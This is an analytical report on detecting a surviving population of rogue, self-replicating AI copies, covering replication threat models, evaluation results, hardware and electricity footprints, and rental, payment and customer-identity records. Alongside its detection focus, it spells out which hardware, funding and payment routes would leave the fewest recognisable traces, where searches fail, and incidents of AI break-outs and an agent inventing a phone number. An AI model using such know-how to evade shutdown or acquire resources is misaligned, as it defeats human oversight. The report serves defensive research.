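# The traces a surviving population of rogue AI copies would have to leave

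## What a surviving population is and what it needs

A rogue AI population is a set of AI copies that keep running or replicating with no human able to direct or stop them. Public accounts up to the end of November 2026 contain no confirmed case. Researchers have studied for several years how such a population could arise, and most of their work is about whether a model could copy itself to machines outside its developer's control and whether anyone would notice. Much less of it is about how to tell whether such a population is gone. If copies got loose and companies and governments switched off every one they knew of, someone would have to judge whether others were still running, and on what evidence.

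*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on the scenario forecast AI 2027, in which AI researchers and former government officials played out a crisis. The AI went rogue openly, and the players unplugged the servers internationally. They still lost, because the lockdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. This is weak evidence about what would happen in reality, since the copies' survival was a move in a game, but it shows why switching off the known machines is not enough when copies could be hiding on others.

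### Copies, weights and agents

"Copy" can mean several things, and any count of survivors depends on which meaning the searchers use. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Inference means running the model to produce output, as opposed to training it. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run the weights. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. A company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access over the internet is an inference provider.

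On their own, a model's weights only turn input into output. To pursue a task over hours or days, the model also needs a harness, the software around it that lets it use tools, keep notes and act in steps. Definitions of self-replication therefore cover more than the weights file. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The definition in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) includes the weights, the harness and the prompt, which contains the written instructions the agent starts from.

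An active copy is one that is running, so it uses hardware and electricity. A dormant copy is a set of stored weights, with or without a harness, that is not running. The distinction matters for any search because nearly all the traces that reveal an active copy come from its running.

A copy of the weights is also different from an agent. One server can load the weights once and answer requests from many harnesses at the same time, each with its own task and notes. Switching off that server stops all those agents at once. Ten disks may also hold the same weights file while no agent is running. If a team reports "forty copies removed", the count is unclear unless the team specifies whether it counted files, machines or agents.

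A clean-up faces two complications. First, an agent may hold no model weights of its own, because its harness can run on an ordinary laptop and send every request to an inference provider. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, points out that such an agent would never need to take its weights anywhere. However, the provider could cut it off once it knew which account to close. Second, the copy need not be the same model as the copier. The commercial models that Air and colleagues tested had no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen instead. Searchers who looked only for the model that originally escaped would miss a population that began this way.

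### How a population would form

In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the rogue replication threat model. As Air and colleagues summarise it, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It has four steps. First, an AI system's weights spread beyond the developer's control. Copies then acquire the computing power they need to run. The population grows, because copies that obtain more computing power than they need can start further copies. Finally, the population withstands attempts by companies and authorities to shut it down.

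*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agent instances that persist as a "shadow population" after the organisation that deployed them believes it has decommissioned them. They use up resources and act without oversight, and no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. Shutting down a server stops every copy on it, however capable the model, but nobody can be sure that the list of servers is complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it claims that monitoring an AI's requests to providers and shutting down servers become ineffective once the AI can replicate reliably.

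The same work makes a better argument, based on selection. Copies that evade detection better or earn more money will tend to outlast the others. If so, the copies that survive a clean-up are not a random sample of the original population. Those already found are the ones that left the most noticeable records, so a team that judges its methods by how easily it found them will overestimate its chances of finding the rest.

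Where METR's model describes the career of a population, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of twenty evaluations from 2025, asks what a single agent would have to be able to do. Its designers used a modified form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works back to the conditions for it. They arrived at four components:

- Obtaining weights: extracting the model's weights from a controlled environment. The tests vary the strength of the security.
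- Replicating onto compute: deploying a working copy on new machines. One test also checks whether that copy can then do the same.
- Obtaining resources: acquiring the money or computing power to run new copies. The tasks include opening a cloud account and passing an identity check.
- Persistence: keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for extended periods.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that cannot do all of these things probably cannot replicate on its own, but success on every component would not guarantee success at the whole chain. In 2025, the best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task, and all seven failed the identity check.

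These components are no longer equally important once a clean-up has begun. A surviving copy already has its weights and a machine to run on. It has to keep its resources and persist, but it does not have to grow. Evidence that models are bad at spreading would therefore give little reassurance about copies already in place.

Models have become more capable since then. Air and colleagues instructed models to break into vulnerable servers and install a working replica. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. A small open-weight model succeeded 33% of the time at installing a replica with its own weights. Because the servers were easy, undefended targets and humans gave the order, these results are only weak evidence about defended networks and no evidence about whether a model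 would try this unprompted.

### Why a running copy must leave a trace

The case for expecting survivors to leave evidence starts from their need for hardware to run on and electricity for as long as they run. Because hardware belongs to somebody, a copy can get a machine only by buying it (directly or through someone acting for it), renting it, stealing someone else's computing power, or borrowing from a willing person. Bollinger and colleagues are interested in infrastructure for much the same reason, since an agent's outputs can look normal while it still needs physical resources.

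A trace here means any record or physical effect that a copy's existence or activity leaves. Every route replaces one kind of trace with another.

| Route to hardware | Traces to expect | Who is placed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | Purchase, delivery, electricity use at the premises | Seller, carrier, electricity supplier |
| Rented | Customer account, payment, usage logs | Cloud company, payment firm |
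| Stolen | Signs of a break-in, unexplained load, a higher bill | The victim, and the victim's suppliers |
| Lent | The lender's own purchases and electricity use, and what the lender knows | The lender, and the lender's suppliers |

Theft leaves no customer account, but it creates a victim who has a reason to investigate. A willing lender has no such reason, but is a witness. The shadow population in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* fits this scheme awkwardly. It belongs with theft because nobody agreed to lend the hardware, but there was no break-in to discover, and the excess usage may show only in the organisation's own usage records and bills.

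A signature is a trace that a copy of a given kind cannot avoid leaving, whether or not anyone looks at it. Electricity use is a signature of every active copy. Other signatures depend on how a copy gets its hardware. A usage record, for example, is a signature only of copies on rented hardware, so investigators can't infer anything from its absence about copies on stolen machines.

The main objection comes from Bollinger and colleagues themselves. They list the need for observable infrastructure among the assumptions of their study that could prove wrong, and they put the traces visible from outside at close to zero for an agent that runs open-weight models entirely on local hardware. Such an agent still leaves traces, since its machine draws power and has an owner, but they can be confined to one building, which makes them less useful to a clean-up team.

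### A trace exists, someone records it, someone recognises it

"It would leave traces" is an ambiguous assurance. It can mean that an effect exists, that somebody records the effect, or that somebody recognises the record for what it is. For any one trace over a given period, the chance of a discovery is a product:

P(discovery) = P(trace exists) × P(someone records it, given that it exists) × P(someone recognises it, given the record)

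In an invented example, the trace is certain to exist, half of the places where it could arise keep records, and analysts recognise one such record in ten. The chance of discovery is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The argument from necessity fixes the first factor at one for a signature but doesn't determine the other two.

An agent's activity can go unrecorded for ordinary reasons. Bollinger and colleagues note that some inference providers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs. On an individual machine, monitoring software can record the files an agent accesses and the programs it starts, in a form the agent would find hard to alter, but only if the owner has installed it, and outsiders cannot see the records.

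Recognising the activity of a rogue AI is harder still. One software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that a local agent on a consumer device leaves traces indistinguishable from those of a human using the same machine. Another interviewee, with a background in security operations, said of years of trying to flag anomalous behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." Both are single opinions from a small set of interviews, though an incident in July 2026 supports them. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that month, it had a record of more than 17,000 actions but still did not know whose model was behind them, according to the security firm Trend Micro. The detection delay is the time between an activity and the moment someone recognises what it is, and in this case excellent records did not eliminate it.

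### What had happened by late 2026

Scientific American reported that the intrusion at Hugging Face was the work of an agent running on OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment. The headlines about "escaped" and "rogue" AI that followed blurred the differences between several kinds of event. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, and breaking out is leaving the environment that was supposed to contain the AI. Full escape, which a surviving population presupposes, would mean that an AI goes on operating beyond the reach of the people responsible for it. Insider infiltration would mean that an AI works against an organisation from within. Writing in October 2026, Sourbut counted breaking in and breaking out as things that had happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as still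 hypothetical.

The Hugging Face case involved both breaking out and breaking in. In Anthropic's incidents that summer, its model Claude reached real systems during security exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes this as unauthorised resource acquisition, which resembles one of RepliBench's components, but the incidents lacked the others. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted by the supply-chain risk firm Interos, that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of these situations. Anthropic is describing its own product, but nothing in the other reports contradicts it.

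This had not changed by 30 November. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into an exploited containment failure (OpenAI and Hugging Face), a misconfigured evaluation (Anthropic), misplaced trust between an AI tool and its host machine, and a controlled study with a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts and records intruders). None of the four is a population that survived an attempt to remove it.

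"No confirmed population" means only that nobody has recognised one. In early 2025 there was also reason to doubt that one existed, even without inspecting logs, because the models of the time failed at tasks that replication seemed to require. That reason had weakened by May 2026, when Air and colleagues got an open-weight model to carry its own weights and harness through three successive machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. As it becomes harder to assume that models cannot replicate, judgements about whether a population exists have to rest more on records, starting with those of the machines themselves.

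## Hardware and electricity

The records a machine leaves depend on what sort of machine it is, and what sort of machine a copy needs depends mainly on memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into memory that the processor can read quickly. For large models this usually means the memory on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The minimum is roughly:

Memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

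The parameters are the numbers in the weights file. Developers often release them at two bytes each, and users can compress them to one byte or half a byte with some loss of quality. Working memory holds the text the model is currently handling, so it grows with the length of a task and the number of requests the model answers at once.

### From parameters to GPUs

The small open-weight model that copied itself in a third of Air and colleagues' runs has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 GB at two bytes each. The researchers ran it on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, which left 26 GB for working memory. Their largest open-weight model has 122 billion parameters, which would take up 244 GB at two bytes each, but they ran it on two H100s with 160 GB between them. Unless part of the model sat in the server's ordinary memory, they must have used a compressed version,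 probably at one byte per parameter (122 GB).

GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, is much larger, with 744 billion parameters according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Its weights would need ten 80 GB GPUs at one byte per parameter and nineteen at two. Both counts fall within the range of 8 to 72 GPUs that an interviewee gave Bollinger and colleagues for frontier systems. Outsiders can't check that range directly for most frontier models because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

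The hardware has to be fast enough as well as have enough memory to hold the model. Models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. An ordinary model has to read all its weights from memory for every token. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so a 54 GB model can produce at most about 37 tokens a second for a single user. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they run tolerably on much slower hardware, but they still need enough memory for all their parameters.

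An open-weight model can run on cheap, old hardware without a GPU. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes a software developer's home experiment with Google's Gemma 4 on an old storage server that cost under $300. The model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion per token. It wrote about 5.2 tokens a second, roughly as fast as a person reads. It took in text at about 16 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token document would take it more than ten minutes to read. This is one person's measurement on one machine, but it is about what the memory arithmetic would predict.

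### From GPUs to power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the system (processors, memory, fans, cooling and losses in the power supply) adds perhaps another 50%, for a total of about 1.05 kW per GPU. The table applies this figure to all the models, although it is too high for an A100 and for any copy that spends much of its time waiting.

| Model | Weights at two bytes per parameter | Weights at one byte | GPUs | Approximate power |
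|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters (Air and colleagues) | 54 GB | 27 GB | 1 | 1 kW |
| 122 billion parameters (Air and colleagues) | 244 GB | 122 GB | 2 | 2 kW |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 10 to 19 | 11 to 20 kW |
| Frontier system (interviewee in Bollinger and colleagues) | Not public | Not public | 8 to 72 | 8 to 76 kW |

A surviving population that occupied 10,000 GPUs could consist of 10,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model or about 140 to 1,250 frontier systems. In either case, the number of agents could be much higher. The GPUs would draw 7 MW, and the whole population about 10.5 MW.

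Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 GW. The population's share would be 0.02%. Published estimates of the world total differ by far more than 1%, and 1% is about 550 MW, enough for more than 500,000 GPUs. Aggregate electricity statistics therefore can't rule out even a very large population.

### Where the load becomes visible

The search has to be local, and what investigators can see locally depends on how much of the load is in one place.

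A copy running flat out on one GPU uses about 9,200 kWh a year, a little less than an average American household, and gives off as much heat as a small electric heater. If it runs in someone's home, the electricity supplier will have a record of the increase. A smart meter typically records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, often enough to show a load that stays constant day and night. But an electric car, a heat pump or a server bought for legitimate work also raises consumption, and a supplier has no reason to investigate a customer who pays. In terms of the earlier formula, the load is almost certain to be recorded but very unlikely to be recognised.

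Larger systems need more power than a domestic supply can provide. A large American house might have a 200-amp supply at 240 volts, or 48 kW, which is too little for a 72-GPU system. Its owner would need a commercial connection, which means applying to the network company and usually involves an electrician and a landlord. These people can confirm that the computers exist and say who asked for the power and when, which is more useful to a clean-up team than the meter reading, although they don't know what the computers are doing.

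A single site running 10,000 GPUs would draw around 10 MW and need transformers, backup generators and rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Satellite images show all of these, and analysts already use such images to estimate the power of the largest data centres. Thermal images may also pick up the site's heat, since nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Finding no unexplained site like this would be good evidence against a secret, purpose-built data centre full of rogue copies. It would be much weaker evidence against the same GPUs spread across existing data centres, because those buildings are already known and expected to give off heat.

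Data centre operators can often measure the power each rack draws. This is informative mainly for racks that should be idle, since GPUs that a customer has paid for are supposed to be busy. If servers that should be idle draw several kilowatts, something is running on them. Power measurements could therefore be a good check on the "shadow populations" described earlier, provided the organisation keeps a list of which machines should be idle.

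### The precedent of illicit cryptocurrency mining

Investigators have found many illicit cryptocurrency mines through their electricity use, though they have not yet found a rogue AI that way. The physical comparison is fairly close because mining computers, like those running AI copies, operate around the clock, turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and need little from outside except power and an internet connection.

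In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they suspected was a cannabis farm. Neighbours had reported visitors at all hours, officers could see heavy wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a strong heat source. Inside, police found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. Heat and power use can give investigators a reason to visit a site, but investigators can't use them to distinguish between operations that use power in the same way. Rogue AI servers would be even harder to tell apart from legitimate ones than computers are from cannabis lamps.

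Malaysia's energy ministry reported in November 2025 that illegal cryptocurrency miners had stolen about 4.6 billion ringgit (US$1.1 billion) of electricity from the national utility since 2020. The thefts took place at 13,827 premises, which works out to about 330,000 ringgit per site. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average site took roughly 730,000 kWh. That is a steady load of about 84 kW if the site ran for one year, or 42 kW if it ran for two. Either way, the average site's power use was closer to that of a large frontier system than to that of a copy on one GPU.

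The Malaysian figures show that a utility can find thousands of hidden computer sites, but they are limited evidence that utilities would find rogue AI. Utilities are good at detecting theft because they can compare the electricity that enters a neighbourhood with the total on customers' meters, and a gap means that somebody is bypassing a meter. A copy whose electricity is paid for leaves no gap. Nobody knows how many mines the utility missed, so we can't tell whether inspectors found 90% of them or 20%. The figures also cover more than five years, so we can infer little from them about how quickly inspectors found any particular mine.

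### Models on television boxes

So far the hardware has been at least a server. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap consumer devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

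Their most concrete result is about running a model rather than spreading one. They split Gemma 4, the 26-billion-parameter model Findley also used, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is about 1.7 GB of weights per box, and each box had 4 GB of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

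At about 1,400 tokens an hour, a copy would produce 34,000 tokens a day, or some 25,000 English words. A 500-word email would take nearly half an hour, and much longer if the model reasoned at length before writing it. A copy this slow could send messages, keep notes and carry out a simple plan over weeks, but it could not keep up with a defender who was changing passwords and closing connections. Tom's Hardware reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours at this speed to set up a working model on a new device. For a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, the estimate is 28 to 51 hours.

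This slowness would hinder a population trying to grow. It matters less to one that only has to survive, because a copy can keep running even if a task takes it three days.

In a separate test of spreading, on eight virtual Android devices in Google's cloud, GLM-5.2 directed the copying and reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, from Apple computers to data-centre chips, which suggests that a mix of unfamiliar machines would not in itself be much of an obstacle.

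The set-up made spreading much easier than it would be in reality. The virtual devices accepted commands without a login, so the model did not have to break into anything, and the researchers therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the virtual devices were far too small for it, and it installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them instead of copying itself. A rogue population made of those copies would not include the model that did the spreading.

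Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right about the trials under the definitions of self-replication set out earlier, which require an agent to deploy its own weights. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, called the framing "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because a model divided over many devices does not behave like a worm or a virus. He still expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. Neither objection affects the TV box measurement, which shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model, however it gets there.

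NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The models that can complete the sequence are currently too big for the devices, and the models that fit make mistakes when they combine the steps.

They forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many general benchmarks, so it forecasts general ability. A small model could reach the same score and still be worse than GLM-5.2 at this job. However, Air and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model has already copied itself, although onto servers with data-centre GPUs, which is much easier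 than fitting onto TV boxes.

### Two million small devices

KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) reports that Kimwolf, a network of hacked machines, infected more than two million devices, mostly unofficial Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman calculate that that many devices could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, one for every 15 boxes. Together, the copies would produce about as much text as 40 H100s.

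Tom's Hardware finds it unimpressive that two million devices have the combined computing power of forty H100s. That is a small total, equal to five ordinary GPU servers. But copies spread across two million devices, in perhaps as many homes, would be harder to remove than copies on five servers in one room.

Electricity use would not help much in finding the boxes. If each draws about 5 watts, two million of them use 10 MW, roughly the same as the 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example and more than 200 times what the equivalent H100s would need. But each box would account for at most 44 kWh a year on a household's bill, and it would have used much of that anyway because it was already plugged in. So a population can use electricity very inefficiently and still be harder to find that way than a single server. Network traffic is a better lead, because a model spread over 15 boxes has to pass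 data between them for every token. The clues that KrebsOnSecurity followed in the Kimwolf case were internet addresses and the online channels where people sold access.

Tom's Hardware estimates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years of work, even at the fastest set-up speed of 28 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is total labour rather than elapsed time, since copies work in parallel and their number grows. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one device would become two million after 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. This assumes that every attempt succeeds and that vulnerable devices never run out, so the real process would be slower and might stall. Defenders would probably have weeks or months to notice such a population, compared with minutes for a conventional worm.

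Zhou and Freeman also cite evidence that a clean-up can work. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by Mirai, an earlier network of hacked household devices, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% where customers received no notification. If a fleet of two million shrank by 92%, the remaining 160,000 devices could still hold more than 10,000 copies of Gemma, at 15 devices per copy. The percentage may be different for rogue AI copies, because Mirai did not have a model that could adapt, but even a clean-up that would count as very successful against ordinary malware could leave a population behind.

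### Do copies need data centres?

Copies of small models don't need powerful hardware. Findley had already shown this before October by running Gemma in a basement 13 times faster than the 15 boxes did. Zhou and Freeman show that even weaker hardware is enough, including devices whose owners never think of them as computers. No one has proven that such a copy can spread from device to device.

The argument that rogue copies would need data centres is stronger for the most capable models. GLM-5.2 needs at least ten 80 GB GPUs at one byte per parameter, and few people have those at home. Bollinger and colleagues argue that every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent has to pass through one of a small number of cloud providers. This is true of a model whose weights stay with its developer, but not of GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. Ten to twenty GPUs fit into one or two cabinets, which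 a university or a medium-sized company could keep on its own premises.

This limits what a search based on electricity could establish. If investigators in some country explained every load above 5 kW, they would have good evidence that no large model was running at full speed on GPUs in one unexplained place. They would still know almost nothing about a 27-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, copies divided over household devices, or copies inside data centres whose loads seemed to have an explanation. The threshold would also have to come down over time, because as small models improve, a given level of ability needs less hardware and power.

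## Renting computing power and paying for it

If a rogue copy rents its machine in a commercial data centre, the electricity records will look ordinary, so investigators will have to examine the rental records instead.

### One rental from start to finish

Suppose a customer rents a machine with eight H100 GPUs for three weeks. Opening an account gives the cloud company an email address, usually a phone number, and the internet address the request came from. Some companies then check a passport or company registration, often through a specialist firm, while others accept anyone whose payment goes through. The customer then picks a machine image, the package of operating system and software that the machine starts from, and loads an AI model's weights. The cloud company logs which account started the machine and how many hours it runs, and later invoices the customer for those hours.

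| Step | Record | Main holder | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Email address, phone number, internet address | Cloud company | Life of the account, then depends on company policy |
| Identity check | Copy of a document, or only the result | Cloud company or verification firm | Varies, and many rentals have no such record |
| Payment | Payer, amount, date | Bank or card company | Five years or more under US and EU money-laundering rules |
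| Machine image | Operating system and software, sometimes the weights | Cloud company, in the customer's storage | Until the customer deletes it or stops paying |
| Usage log | Machine type, start and stop times | Cloud company | Often 90 to 400 days by default |
| Invoice | Customer, hours, price | Cloud company and customer | Several years, for tax |

The records that last longest contain the least about what the machine was doing. A clean-up team that began its search a year after this rental ended could probably learn who had paid and for how many hours, but it would be unlikely to recover the disk that had held the weights. Even during the rental, a cloud company doesn't normally look at what its customers run.

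Customers can also rent computing power through a broker. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes how Ornn, a company that trades in computing power, places capacity from data centres with startups that want short contracts. The data centre may know only the broker, in which case investigators would have to ask the broker who used the machine.

An agent that buys inference leaves no machine image, but the inference provider handles every word the model reads and writes. If the provider keeps that text, it can recognise what the customer is doing much more easily than a cloud company could. Outsiders need inside access or legal process to see either kind of record, so Bollinger and colleagues class the most informative traces of an agent as closed.

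### What a population would cost

The cost of renting GPUs around the clock is simple to work out:

Annual cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × 8,760 hours

At an assumed $2.50 an hour, 1,000 GPUs cost about $21.9 million a year. Actual prices in autumn 2026 were somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. Nebius, a large GPU rental company, raised its on-demand price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

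| Price per H100-hour | Basis | 1,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Assumption | $21.9 million |
| $2.74 | Transactions (EconoTimes) | $24.0 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | $30.9 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius on demand (Asianet Newsable) | $39.4 million |

Budgets based on older prices will probably be too low. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices had risen 35% since January for the H100 and had risen 160% for the newer H200.

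Renting one H100 at $2.74 an hour to run a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model continuously would cost about $24,000 a year. Running GLM-5.2 on ten GPUs would cost $240,000 a year, and a frontier system on 72 GPUs about $1.7 million. A copy that only has to survive could run for less time, and an hour a day on one H100 would cost $1,000 a year.

An agent could buy inference instead of renting hardware. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. That is about $27,400 a year, slightly more than the rented H100. The estimate leaves out the text the model reads, which providers also charge for. Agents often reread long notes and documents, so the real bill could be considerably higher.

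Agents that share GPUs are far cheaper to run. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, provided the GPUs are fully busy. At those prices, an agent producing 5 million tokens a day would cost $0.60 to $1.75 a day. A thousand such agents would cost about $220,000 to $640,000 a year, compared with $27 million if each bought inference at $75 a day. Few operators keep their GPUs fully busy, so a realistic figure would be higher. But the gap is wide enough that investigators could not tell from a stream of payments how many agents it supported, and a search for payments in the millions could miss a thousand agents.

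### Where the money would come from

METR's 2024 account of rogue replication suggested that 5% of the market for business email compromise would bring rogue agents hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In this fraud, someone impersonates a supplier or an executive by email and gets a company to pay money into the wrong account. The FBI received 21,442 complaints of it in 2024, with losses of about $2.77 billion. On those figures alone, 5% would be $139 million, enough to rent about 5,800 H100s at the October transaction price.

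In the same figures, the average loss was about $129,000, so a population that rented 1,000 H100s would need around 186 frauds of average size every year, and more if banks froze some of the money or accomplices took a share. Most of the victims would notice and many would complain, but they would report a fraud, not an AI, and 186 complaints are less than 1% of what the FBI already receives. In terms of the earlier formula, somebody would very probably record the trace, but the chance that anyone would recognise it from the complaints alone is small.

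Investigators would have a better chance of finding rogue copies if they traced payments. Stolen funds that reach a GPU rental company are a useful lead, although human fraudsters also use AI and may pay for it the same way.

Earning wages from online work would leave a less noticeable trail, because customers who receive satisfactory work have no reason to complain. The platform or employer would still have a name, tax details and a bank account on record. A copy would have to earn about $66 a day to rent one H100. Competition might limit this income, because customers can buy the same models directly and pay only for the inference.

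Human workers have already hidden on company payrolls. North Korean IT workers took remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, helped some of them by keeping their work laptops running in her home. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million between 2020 and 2023. It lasted about three years even though the employers had payroll records throughout. At current prices, that income would have rented more than 200 H100s for the whole period.

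It is less clear whether agents could earn enough this way to cover their costs. Bollinger and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent developed an app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with a single human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, the agent cut its running costs by a factor of ten without being told to. In a separate instance it made up a phone number, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs afterwards. The experiment shows that an agent can complete a commercial process that involves filling in forms, but not that it could make a profit. The invented phone number also shows that details in an account record may be false.

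### Cryptocurrency and payments by agents

Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read and that is very hard to alter. An entry contains the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but no names.

Tracing firms try to work out which addresses have the same owner. In Bitcoin, one payment often draws on several addresses, which suggests a shared owner because normally only someone who holds the keys to all of them can make it. The firms also label addresses that belong to known businesses. If the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identity, police can demand the name behind the account. Police can learn much less if the exchange doesn't check, or if the currency conceals addresses and amounts, as Monero does. Transfers between two customers of the same exchange may appear only in the exchange's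 private records.

Even when every transfer is on the public record, it can take years to make an arrest. Thieves took almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016, and anyone could watch the coins move from that day on. In February 2022, five and a half years later, American authorities arrested two people on money laundering charges.

A rogue copy's payment address may have no person behind it. Police could still follow the money to whoever accepted it, and a GPU company that accepted it would know which machine it had supplied in return. The ledger won't show that the payer is an AI. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees warned that analysts risk overestimating what blockchain records reveal about a specific agent.

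New payment systems meant for legitimate agents change which records a purchase leaves. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, divides a payment into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. Under x402, one of the main designs, an online service answers an agent's request with a price and an address to pay, and the agent repeats the request with proof of payment. The service can complete the sale without opening an account for the customer, so the records in the first two rows of the rental table may be missing, although the payment can appear on a public ledger. Some other designs settle many small payments privately and put only the total on the blockchain.

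Mastercard's Agent Pay keeps more of the usual payment chain. The agent pays with card credentials that a customer has delegated to it, and the card network authorises each payment separately. Skyfire's "Know Your Agent" system attaches a verified identity to the agent. Investigators would benefit if services required systems like these. But Zhang and colleagues point out that even when an agent is identified, the record of a payment can be separate from any record of the service the agent received, so investigators might know that an agent had paid a company $400 without knowing what it had bought.

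### Customer identification in law

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to verify who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for cloud companies in January 2024, following executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023 (Arnold & Porter, 2024). American cloud companies would have to identify their foreign customers. They would also have to report foreign transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Identifying customers would help a clean-up more than the reports would, because a rogue population has to run models but doesn't have to train any.

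The proposal would create much of the record that investigators would want. According to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital rights group CDT, companies would have to keep each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, and card number or cryptocurrency wallet, as well as the time and internet address of every access. CDT objected to the amount of data and how long companies would hold it. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal defined cloud infrastructure broadly enough to include proxy services and domain name services. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, although the entry relies on a copy of the text from March 2025.

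A rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is meant instead to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies from China, or certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into 758 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. Suppliers must also ask foreign data centres about their customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

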